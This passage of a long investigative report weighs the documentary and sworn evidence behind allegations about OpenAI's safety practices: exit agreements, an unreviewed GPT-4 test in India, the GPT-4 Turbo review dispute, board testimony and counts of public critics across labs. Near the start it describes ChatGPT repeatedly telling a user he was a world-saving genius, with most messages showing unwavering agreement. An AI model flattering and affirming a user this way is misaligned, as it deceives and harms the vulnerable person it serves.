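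Telling whether a company hid a finding or never made it can require its internal records, as in the case of a ChatGPT user named Brooks. ChatGPT had told him repeatedly that he was a genius who could save the world. Adler later took a sample of 200 messages from these conversations and ran classifiers on it, which are programs that automatically label messages. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. OpenAI had helped develop these classifiers but had not committed to using them, and it is unclear whether it was running any safety classifiers on ChatGPT's conversations at the time.

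If the classifiers were running and someone saw their warnings, OpenAI knew about the problem while it was happening. If nobody had got round to switching them on, the process was weak. If managers left them off because of what they might show, that was avoidance. OpenAI's system logs could show whether the classifiers were running, but if they were off, only messages between the people responsible could explain why.

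## What documents and sworn testimony confirm

Elon Musk's lawsuit gave outsiders a rare look at the kind of internal messages that could settle such questions. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence early in 2026, according to Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026). They included parts of the depositions (sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial) of Sam Altman, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, former chief technology officer Mira Murati and former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Jurors saw more of the evidence that spring, but they found that Musk had sued too late, so they never had to decide which witnesses to believe. Readers have to weigh the testimony themselves, alongside the contracts and company statements made public in 2024.

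### Four kinds of proof

Unsworn recollection is the weakest evidence in this dispute. A former employee who talks to a reporter may misremember or repeat what a colleague told her, and nobody cross-examines her. Sworn testimony is better, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side's lawyers can question her. A document from the time is usually better still, because its author could not have shaped it to suit a later lawsuit. An admission by the company is the strongest evidence, because the company has every reason to deny a damaging claim if it can.

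This order is only a rough guide. The account Daniel Kokotajlo gave a newspaper of the GPT-4 test in India was secondhand and not under oath, and Microsoft denied it, but it turned out to be correct. Sutskever's 2023 memo about Altman is a document from the time, and he later confirmed under oath that he wrote it, but much of it repeats what one colleague had told him.

The trial exhibits listed by The Verge (2026) include a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed to Musk an AI lab where safety would be "a first-class requirement". The email is strong evidence of what he wrote in 2015, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI tested a model properly in 2023. A lawyer's question proves nothing unless a witness agrees with it, which matters in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

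### The exit agreements

The claim about exit agreements has the best support. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees stood to lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, unless they promised never to criticise the company. Vox then published documents with terms that let OpenAI cancel those shares. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake, and Saunders later described the same choice to the Senate under oath.

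OpenAI conceded most of this. Altman apologised publicly that month, writing that he should have known about the provision but had not, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a letter to senators dated 31 July 2024, OpenAI said it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. According to the letter to Altman published by Senator Warren's office, OpenAI told them this in May and wrote to them again in July, when it also updated the relevant documents.

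The contracts contained the terms, and both a sworn witness and the company have confirmed this. No public evidence shows that OpenAI ever used them to cancel anyone's shares, but a threat can silence people even if no one carries it out. For an employee who has $1 million in vested equity and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the company would enforce the clause, a single critical post has an expected cost of $100,000.

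Whether Altman knew about the provision is less certain. His signature on related documents is a reason to doubt his denial, but nobody has produced a message in which he discusses the clause.

The former employees also said the agreements broke federal law. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, which forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations to it. Their accompanying letter, dated 1 July, alleged four faults in OpenAI's agreements:

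- The ban on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the commission.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained securities violations.
- They had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

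The whistleblowers called these "systemic violations" and wanted the commission to act even if OpenAI was already reforming. OpenAI told the senators that its employee handbook now makes clear that staff may report to any government agency, but the complaint concerned contracts employees had already signed. The commission is not known to have ruled publicly on the matter, so the wording of the contracts is much better established than the claim that it was illegal.

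### The GPT-4 test in India

The allegation about the India test has the strongest proof of any about skipped safety reviews. Microsoft first denied Kokotajlo's account, but later admitted that it had used GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board approved it.

The test also seems inconsistent with what OpenAI was telling the public. Warren's letter cites a March 2022 post in which OpenAI described "pre-deployment risk analysis" as standard practice. In the same post, OpenAI committed to safety and policy research even if that made its products somewhat less commercially useful. A reader of that post would have expected someone to assess GPT-4 before members of the public used it, though it would be too strong to say that OpenAI broke its word, since Microsoft ran the test.

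In her deposition for the trial, McCauley agreed that Altman's failure to tell the directors about the test was one of the reasons they dismissed him. Rosie Campbell, the former AGI Readiness employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, explained why the test mattered to her. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

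Campbell's view of the risk deserves some weight because a more frightening answer would have helped the side that called her as a witness. Given her view, the test clearly illustrates a weak process but is a poor example of a hidden danger.

The published extracts from McCauley's deposition do not give the date when Altman learned of the test. If he knew before Microsoft began it, he let Microsoft bypass a review and did not tell the board. If he learned of it months later, he was slow to report Microsoft's breach. Emails between OpenAI and Microsoft from late 2022 would probably show which it was.

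### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The 2023 argument inside OpenAI over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is easy to confuse with the India test. It concerned the same safety board and centered on a conversation between Altman and Murati.

In a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She testified that this was false, as Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman lied to her* (2026). She then made sure the board reviewed the model.

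A different version came up in court the next day. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo's premise was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

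Lawyers may ask an expert to assume facts they hope to prove. Schizer did not witness the events, and his job was to say what would follow from the assumed facts. Murati's testimony supports the charge that Altman made a false statement but undercuts the charge that OpenAI released an unreviewed model. If she is right, the model did get its review, and half of the premise Schizer was given is wrong. Someone who read only about Schizer's evidence could easily believe both charges.

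Three witnesses support the claim about the false statement, but their accounts may not be independent. Sutskever included the claim in a 52-page memo that he sent to the independent directors in 2023, in a section on Altman "lying to Mira" about Kwon's opinion. McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots to that effect. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman was for or against a review.

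> "I've learned the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

Sutskever added that he had learned no new facts that changed his view. But his evidence and McCauley's both seem to trace back to Murati, so together with hers they should not count as three separate confirmations. The screenshots do show that Murati was complaining about this in 2023, before Musk sued, and did not invent it for the trial.

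She does not seem to be Altman's enemy, either. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and testified that he was at times deceptive and set executives against one another. But she also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned (凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), in Chinese).

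Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. An honest misunderstanding is possible. For example, Kwon might have said that no contract required a review but that OpenAI should do one anyway, and Altman might have remembered only the first part. Murati could observe that the two men's accounts differed, and she was sure that they did, but she inferred that Altman knew his own account was wrong. Kwon could say what he told each of them, though a message he wrote at the time would be stronger evidence.

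*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* points out that the allegation had already appeared in a New Yorker investigation of Altman in April 2026. The trial added a former executive's sworn testimony to the magazine's report, though accounts of the trial often treat the allegation itself as a revelation.

Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). If the reviews were that loose, the safety board's approval of GPT-4 Turbo would show that OpenAI followed its procedure but give only modest assurance that the model was safe.

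### What the directors were told

Toner and McCauley gave much fuller evidence about what Altman kept from OpenAI's board than about what the company kept from the public. A lawyer put six incidents to McCauley, and she agreed that each had added to the directors' concerns before they dismissed him:

1. Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
2. He told the directors that the safety board had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4.
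3. He did not tell them that Microsoft had released a GPT-4 test in India without a safety review.
4. He did not tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
5. He misreported McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board.
6. He wrongly said the legal department had told him that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

The lawyer supplied most of the wording, and McCauley answered several items with only a yes. This matters most for the enhancements to GPT-4. The question implies that the safety board had not approved all three, but McCauley's answer does not establish which of them lacked approval or whether Altman knew. If he did, he knowingly gave a false account of a safety review to the people whose job was to oversee him, which is worse than being late with a review. The safety board's own list of approvals would at least show which enhancements lacked approval.

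The evidence on ChatGPT is better. Toner testified that she learned of its release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". A third former director, Shivon Zilis, said the entire board had voiced extreme concern about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly neutral, but her account agrees with those of two directors without such ties. The sworn testimony of three directors is good evidence that the board had no warning, but it is not evidence that anyone had found a danger in ChatGPT.

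Toner also described the long argument over new directors. The board had considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. She said Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups and "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked". It was not improper for him to want directors with business experience. McCauley said the failure to agree made existing worries worse.

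In another example, Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI start-up fund, although he was supposed to be a director without a financial interest in the company. The board found out after investors questioned D'Angelo, another director, over dinner. The example supports her general view that Altman was not candid, but it does not concern the safety of the models.

The directors' case also has weaknesses. Sutskever said the process of removing Altman was rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". His memo named people the directors might want to question, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up. Murati also testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

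OpenAI's lawyer also brought out reasons to doubt Toner's neutrality. Sutskever recalled that she had published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and he thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He also recalled a very brief discussion of merging the two companies on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, and said Toner was the most supportive of the directors. A preference for Anthropic is more likely to have affected her judgement of Altman's character than her memory of how she heard about ChatGPT.

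McCauley told the court that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Much of what the public hears about OpenAI's safety also comes from the CEO. If he gave an incomplete picture to directors with legal authority over him, senators and journalists had little chance of getting a fuller one. But nearly all the incidents McCauley listed concern who approved something and who heard about it, and none is a finding about what a model could do.

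She drew a lesson about regulation from the episode, saying it is "very suboptimal" if everything comes down to one chief executive's decisions when the public good is at stake.

### Rosie Campbell's evidence

Twelve former employees signed the brief, but only Campbell's account of the company clearly reached the jury. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, after the company dissolved the AGI Readiness team. She said people commonly talked about AGI and safety when she arrived, but "over time it became more like a product-focused organization". She had also worried that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked similar safety experience.

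Campbell testified that OpenAI offered members of the closed teams a chance to find other jobs in the company, but that she had not seen one that would let her do the work she wanted. Her testimony partly supports the company's statement that it had moved the work elsewhere. But she thought OpenAI's mission would be hard to achieve without the work those teams had been doing.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was superior to that of Musk's xAI. This was awkward for Musk, who presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original purpose. It also weakens the suggestion that OpenAI is unusually careless, though it does not address the complaint that OpenAI did less than it had promised.

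Two news outlets reported her other concession differently. According to TechCrunch, she acknowledged that building AGI probably required significant funding, but said a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission she had signed up for. Piedmont Exedra reported that she accepted the need for computing power to develop commercial products but called it "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Both reports can be accurate if she thought OpenAI could serve humanity without building AGI itself. Either way, she gave some support to Altman's argument that the old nonprofit could not have paid for the research.

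Most of her testimony was about the company's direction and priorities. She was well placed to notice how her colleagues' conversations changed, and cross-examination did not undermine that part of her account. But a company can shift from research to products and still review each product carefully, so her general impression of OpenAI proves less than her specific evidence about India.

### The promise of computing power

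OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be provided over four years, but it closed the team after ten months. Unlike in the dispute over exit agreements, the public document here records the promise, and the breach is hard to see.

Three sources suggest that the team received much less than it expected:

| Evidence that the team went short | Kind of proof | Its limit |
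|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike's posts when he resigned as co-head | Unsworn, first-hand | "Struggling" for computing power is not an amount |
| William Saunders's Senate testimony about the team's leaders | Sworn, from a team member | He gave the senators no allocation figures |
| Press reports from 2024 that the team never received its 20% | Unsworn, from unnamed people | Readers cannot check how the sources measured it |

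OpenAI's wording of the promise makes the breach hard to measure. To use invented figures, if the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it owed the team 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. If the company's total use then grew to 250 units a year, the team's five would be 2% of it. Management could say it was on schedule even though a researcher who had expected a fifth of the company's computing power would feel cheated.

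Management could also have planned to provide most of the 20 units in the later years, after the team had grown, but that fits poorly with Leike's complaint. He wanted more effort spent on preparing for the next generation of models, and he said his team had gone short while it existed. OpenAI then closed the team, so nobody was left to receive the remaining units.

Kwon's broader description of the promise in his reply to the senators doesn't resolve this. On this evidence, the team probably got less computing power than its leaders needed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less, or whether the company was behind schedule when it closed the team. A monthly log of the computing power Superalignment requested and received would show both, and OpenAI must have kept a similar record to run its machines.

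### Claims that still lack a public record

Saunders's sworn statement that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 is the most serious claim without a supporting document. Later reports of staff warnings about security make it more believable, but no public access list, audit or repair record shows what the weakness was, how long it lasted or who knew.

OpenAI's general statements about investing in security neither confirm nor deny what he said. If the company has since fixed the weakness, it could let an outside auditor check the old records without publishing them.

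The minutes of the Deployment Safety Board would be equally useful, because they should show when its members first discussed the India test, which enhancements to GPT-4 they approved and when they reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. The public knows about all three mainly from people who were arguing over whether Altman should keep his job.

A full account of Altman's dismissal may also exist. After he returned, a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed Sutskever. OpenAI published only a short summary in March 2024, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. That conclusion favours the company, but outsiders can't check it against the interviews. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

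McCauley had doubts about Taylor's independence because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. She recalled that Taylor himself had mentioned his many connections to Altman as a possible problem. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either man. The investigators' notes would show whether they asked Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, and how Kwon answered.

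Sutskever also wrote a separate memo critical of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy in October 2025, but Musk's lawyers complained that they had not received it. Nothing in the published part of the deposition indicates that the memo concerned safety.

No witness in the published testimony described a dangerous test result that OpenAI had hidden. This is some evidence that there was none, since Musk's lawyers could demand internal documents and would have wanted to show the jury such a result. But they had little reason to search years of test logs for one, because they were trying to prove that OpenAI had betrayed a charity, and the judge did not want a debate about the dangers of AI.

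## Why most public allegations have come from OpenAI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns OpenAI, including the lawsuit, the court filing and most of the letters and resignation essays. This could mean that OpenAI treated risk more carelessly than its competitors, or that its staff had more reasons to speak up or found it easier to do so.

### A count by company

The table lists people who, since 2024, have publicly complained under their own names about how a frontier lab or the whole industry handles risk. Many of the names come from the right-to-warn letter, the Senate hearing and Goldman's list of the twelve people behind the court brief. Each person appears once, however many documents they signed. People who criticised the industry in general appear under the frontier lab they last worked for.

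| Company | First complained in 2024 or 2025 | First complained in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Adler, Aschenbrenner, Brundage, Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Hedley, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Leike, Markov, Richard Ngo, Sastry, Saunders, Toner, Wainwright, Jeffrey Wu, Ziegler | Balesni, Hitzig, Korbak, Robinson, Wang | 23 |
| Google, including DeepMind | Kumar, Mitchell, Nanda | Alex Turner | 4 |
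| Anthropic | None | Coxon, Mrinank Sharma, Shaya Zarkesh | 3 |
| Meta | Harris | None | 1 |
| xAI | None | None | 0 |

OpenAI accounts for 23 of the 31 people on the list, or about three-quarters. The list surely misses people whose complaints got little coverage, and some of the choices behind it are debatable, though none would change which company comes first. It includes Brundage, who said only that no lab was ready for AGI, and Hitzig, whose complaint was about advertising. It leaves out Murati, Sutskever and McCauley because they were answering lawyers' questions. Coxon criticised OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and four more former OpenAI employees signed only the letter to the attorneys general. The starting date also excludes Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over her work on bias in AI.

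OpenAI's size doesn't explain why most public allegations have come from there. More than 700 employees backed Altman's return in November 2023, so the 18 critics over the next two years represent roughly one for every 40 employees. At Anthropic, 533 employees signed a joint letter in July 2026, so its three critics represent at most one for every 178. Google is far larger than either company. These rates are very rough because the signature counts are only minimums for the number of staff, and some of the 18 had left OpenAI before 2023.

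The number of people who leave a lab is probably a better basis for comparison than the number it employs, since nearly everyone in the table spoke after leaving. Zarkesh (2026) wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that "not many people leave Anthropic". Suppose, with invented figures, that two labs are equally careless and that one in ten people who leave each lab speaks out. If 200 people leave one lab and 40 leave the other, the first will have 20 public critics and the second will have four.

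### What critics of the other labs said

Jacob Coxon became Anthropic's best-known critic when he resigned from the company in early September 2026. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

He also claims that insiders say less in public than they believe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he heard the same people express fear in private. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he later told WIRED his Anthropic colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time".

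One person says he heard executives express different expectations in private than in public. He didn't name them in his widely quoted posts and interviews, so readers can't compare their private and public statements.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what would happen as the pressure grew. He did not accuse the company of neglecting a safety test or hiding a result. He had been there for only four months, which left him little time to see much. Most of his three years in the industry were at OpenAI, so counting him as an Anthropic critic is somewhat arbitrary. He also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction.

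Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter that is even less clearly an allegation. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society and within the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*. He did not say what the pressures were or what anyone had set aside. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

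Some coverage made Sharma's letter sound more pointed. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported him as saying that the safety team faced these pressures, and linked them to concerns about bioterrorism. In the letter, Sharma listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism among his achievements at Anthropic, and said the company had put them into use. After leaving, he planned to write and perhaps study poetry.

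Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* notes that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week. She objected to advertising that could draw on what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears or relationships. Her objection is specific enough for readers to agree or disagree with, which is hardly true of Sharma's warning.

Shaya Zarkesh gives the clearest account of what might be going wrong at Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing his letter in November 2026. He still believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world, but he thinks this sincerity is part of the problem. If people at Anthropic believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep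 it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety principles.

He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that makes AI more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to see pushing forward as desirable. His account is closest to an allegation of a broken commitment, though a company can also change its strategy openly because circumstances have changed.

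The complaints from Google are mostly general. Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda signed a letter that accused no company by name, and Margaret Mitchell told the Senate mainly about how companies choose data and reward staff. Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in October 2026 about AI that works against everyone.

### Testing the explanations

OpenAI's practices may have been worse. Coxon, who knows more than one lab, partly supports this explanation. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. OpenAI's critics also had more specific things to complain about, such as the one-week test of GPT-4o, and the company has confirmed several of them. Anthropic's critics wrote mainly about the effects of competition.

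But the number of critics is a poor guide to which lab is the most dangerous. Rosie Campbell rated OpenAI's approach to safety above xAI's, yet the table lists nobody from xAI. William Saunders told the Senate that the incentives to deploy quickly "apply to the entire industry", as quoted in TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. Financial Express reported that David Robinson, who called OpenAI's culture broken, also described incidents like the Hugging Face attack as "typical of the industry".

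OpenAI's large promises explain more. People who joined because of the nonprofit's mission will mind if the company gives it up. If so, few critics should come from Meta or xAI, which promised less about safety, and some should come from Anthropic once its staff think it has drifted from its ideals. Both predictions fit the table. Zarkesh wrote later than the OpenAI staff who felt let down, but in a very similar way.

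The board crisis of 2023 and the exit agreements help explain the timing of the allegations. The right-to-warn letter appeared a few weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from their non-disparagement terms, and Todor Markov traced his distrust of Altman to those agreements. But Kokotajlo and Leike spoke out before the company had released everyone.

Former OpenAI staff also helped one another. The right-to-warn letter and the court brief shared a lawyer and four signatories, and 13 of the 23 critics from OpenAI signed at least one of them. Joining a letter that others have signed is much easier than writing one alone. Excluding everyone who signed either document leaves 16 critics, 10 of them from OpenAI, still a clear majority. This exclusion probably overcorrects, since Saunders and Kokotajlo would surely have spoken out anyway.

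Critics at other companies may have got less attention in 2024, when OpenAI was the best-known AI company. That had changed by 2026, at least for Anthropic, since even Sharma's vague letter made international news.

Contracts are harder to compare. In 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had also routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. These terms were milder than OpenAI's, so they don't explain why Anthropic had fewer critics. Google's rules did not deter everyone from speaking out, since Nanda signed the right-to-warn letter by name while working there.

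Finally, people who were unhappy at OpenAI could move to Anthropic and keep doing the same work. Leike and Markov did, and a list of Anthropic staff from July 2026 includes a William Saunders and a Daniel M Ziegler, who may be the right-to-warn signatories with the same names. Someone who already distrusted OpenAI and then grew worried about Anthropic had fewer options. Coxon had worked at both labs and left the industry. This makes it easier to criticize OpenAI publicly when leaving than to do the same at Anthropic, although a comfortable job at a rival can also make people lose interest in a public fight.

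The promises, the crisis and the network of former colleagues explain the wave of allegations in 2024 and 2025 better than a difference in safety between OpenAI and other companies does. OpenAI's practices mattered too, because the former colleagues would have had little to publicise without the exit agreements and the rushed tests.

### The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

The joint letter *Pacing the Frontier* gives a rough idea of how many people are worried but accuse nobody. It appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their main fear was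 recursive self-improvement.

The signatories wanted the option of a pause later, but did not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause".

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list made on the day of the launch, shows where they worked:

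| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Ranking the companies by signatures nearly reverses their ranking by number of public critics. Anthropic had produced one public critic by then, and he had been vague, yet the company supplied almost half of the signatures. Having few public critics clearly did not mean that its staff were unworried.

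The letter was also safe to sign. Amodei signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Management's attitude may have affected how many employees signed. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and only 62 people from his much larger company had signed.

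Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. If that many withheld their names from a letter their own executives supported, far more would probably hesitate to accuse those executives.

Danny Sawyer of Google signed the letter even though he thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". That is a fair criticism of the chief executives who signed or endorsed the letter, but a much less fair one of a junior engineer.

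### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026, former employees of three labs spoke at a New York City Council hearing. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner described a reckless culture at the companies, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path. Turner said that "with reasonably high chance" the country was building its own adversary. None of them described a new incident at a particular lab in the press accounts, so the hearing added more warnings about the industry than evidence about any company.

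Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that Council Speaker Julie Menin said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's AI company, by then called SpaceXAI, did not attend even after the city issued a subpoena.

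Menin asked the four to estimate the probability of the worst catastrophe, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer's answer was more reasonable than that, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability. But she could have told the council what range of probabilities her colleagues believe, which is the kind of information Coxon says executives keep private.

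Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that lawmakers also asked about the researchers OpenAI had fired for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether that was why they were fired. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

### Whether the pattern still holds

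OpenAI's share of new critics has fallen, from 18 of the 22 people who first complained in 2024 or 2025 to five of the nine who did so in 2026. With numbers this small, one more joint letter could reverse the trend. Nolan wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes until Coxon. Coxon drew more attention than any earlier critic of either company.

Warnings about where AI is heading now come from several labs, but most detailed accounts of something going wrong inside a company still come from OpenAI. Robinson wrote about particular security failures, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote about their own dismissals.

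### What silence shows

People keep quiet for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as unvested shares, a contract, loyalty to colleagues or the hope of changing the company from within, so their silence doesn't show that they are satisfied. In July 2026, for example, the *Pacing the Frontier* list included Coxon, Robinson, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who were all still employed and had kept quiet. Nothing about their signatures set them apart from hundreds of others, but by early October, about ten weeks later, all five had left and publicly criticised a former employer.

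The absence of allegations from a company's employees is more informative when they have shown that they are willing to discuss risks publicly. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, wrote publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align their systems. If people who say such things under their own names don't mention a concealed test result, that is modest evidence that they don't know of one. The lack of named critics from xAI is not similar evidence, because nobody there has said anything comparable in public.

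## Tech workers who did bring out suppressed research

Since 2021, current and former employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have given journalists and Congress internal research that the company had kept private. Meta also trains large AI models, but this research concerned social media and virtual reality. The cases are a useful standard for judging the allegations about AI because outsiders could read and date much of the research and compare it with what executives were saying at the time.

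### Frances Haugen and the Instagram slides

Frances Haugen joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2019 as a product manager and worked on political misinformation and later on counter-espionage. She gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, which published *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) on 14 September 2021. The article reported that the company's researchers had repeatedly found Instagram harmful to a sizable share of young users. The researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". They also concluded that comparing oneself with others was a worse problem on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat.

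The dates make this a documented case. The researchers made their findings in 2019 and 2020, and a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited their research. In March 2021 he told Congress that the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. In May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that its effect on teenagers' wellbeing was probably "quite small". In August two senators asked Facebook for its internal research. Facebook sent them a six-page letter that included none of the studies, which it called proprietary.

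Zuckerberg's statement to Congress was incomplete but true, since his researchers had found benefits as well as harms. When a member asked whether the company had studied effects on children, he said he believed it had. The August letter is better evidence of withholding, because the senators had asked for specific research that the company had but did not hand over.

Haugen told the Senate that October that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook" (Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*). During the hearing, a company spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that she had never worked on child safety or Instagram. That objection mattered much less than it would have for a witness relying only on memory, because people who did work on Instagram had written the slides.

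### How much the slides could prove

Facebook objected that the newspaper had misread the research. Its head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), wrote in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that on 11 of 12 problems, all except body image, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. The table shows five of the 12 problems.

| Problem the girl already had | Instagram made it better | No effect | Made it worse |
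|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | About a third |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
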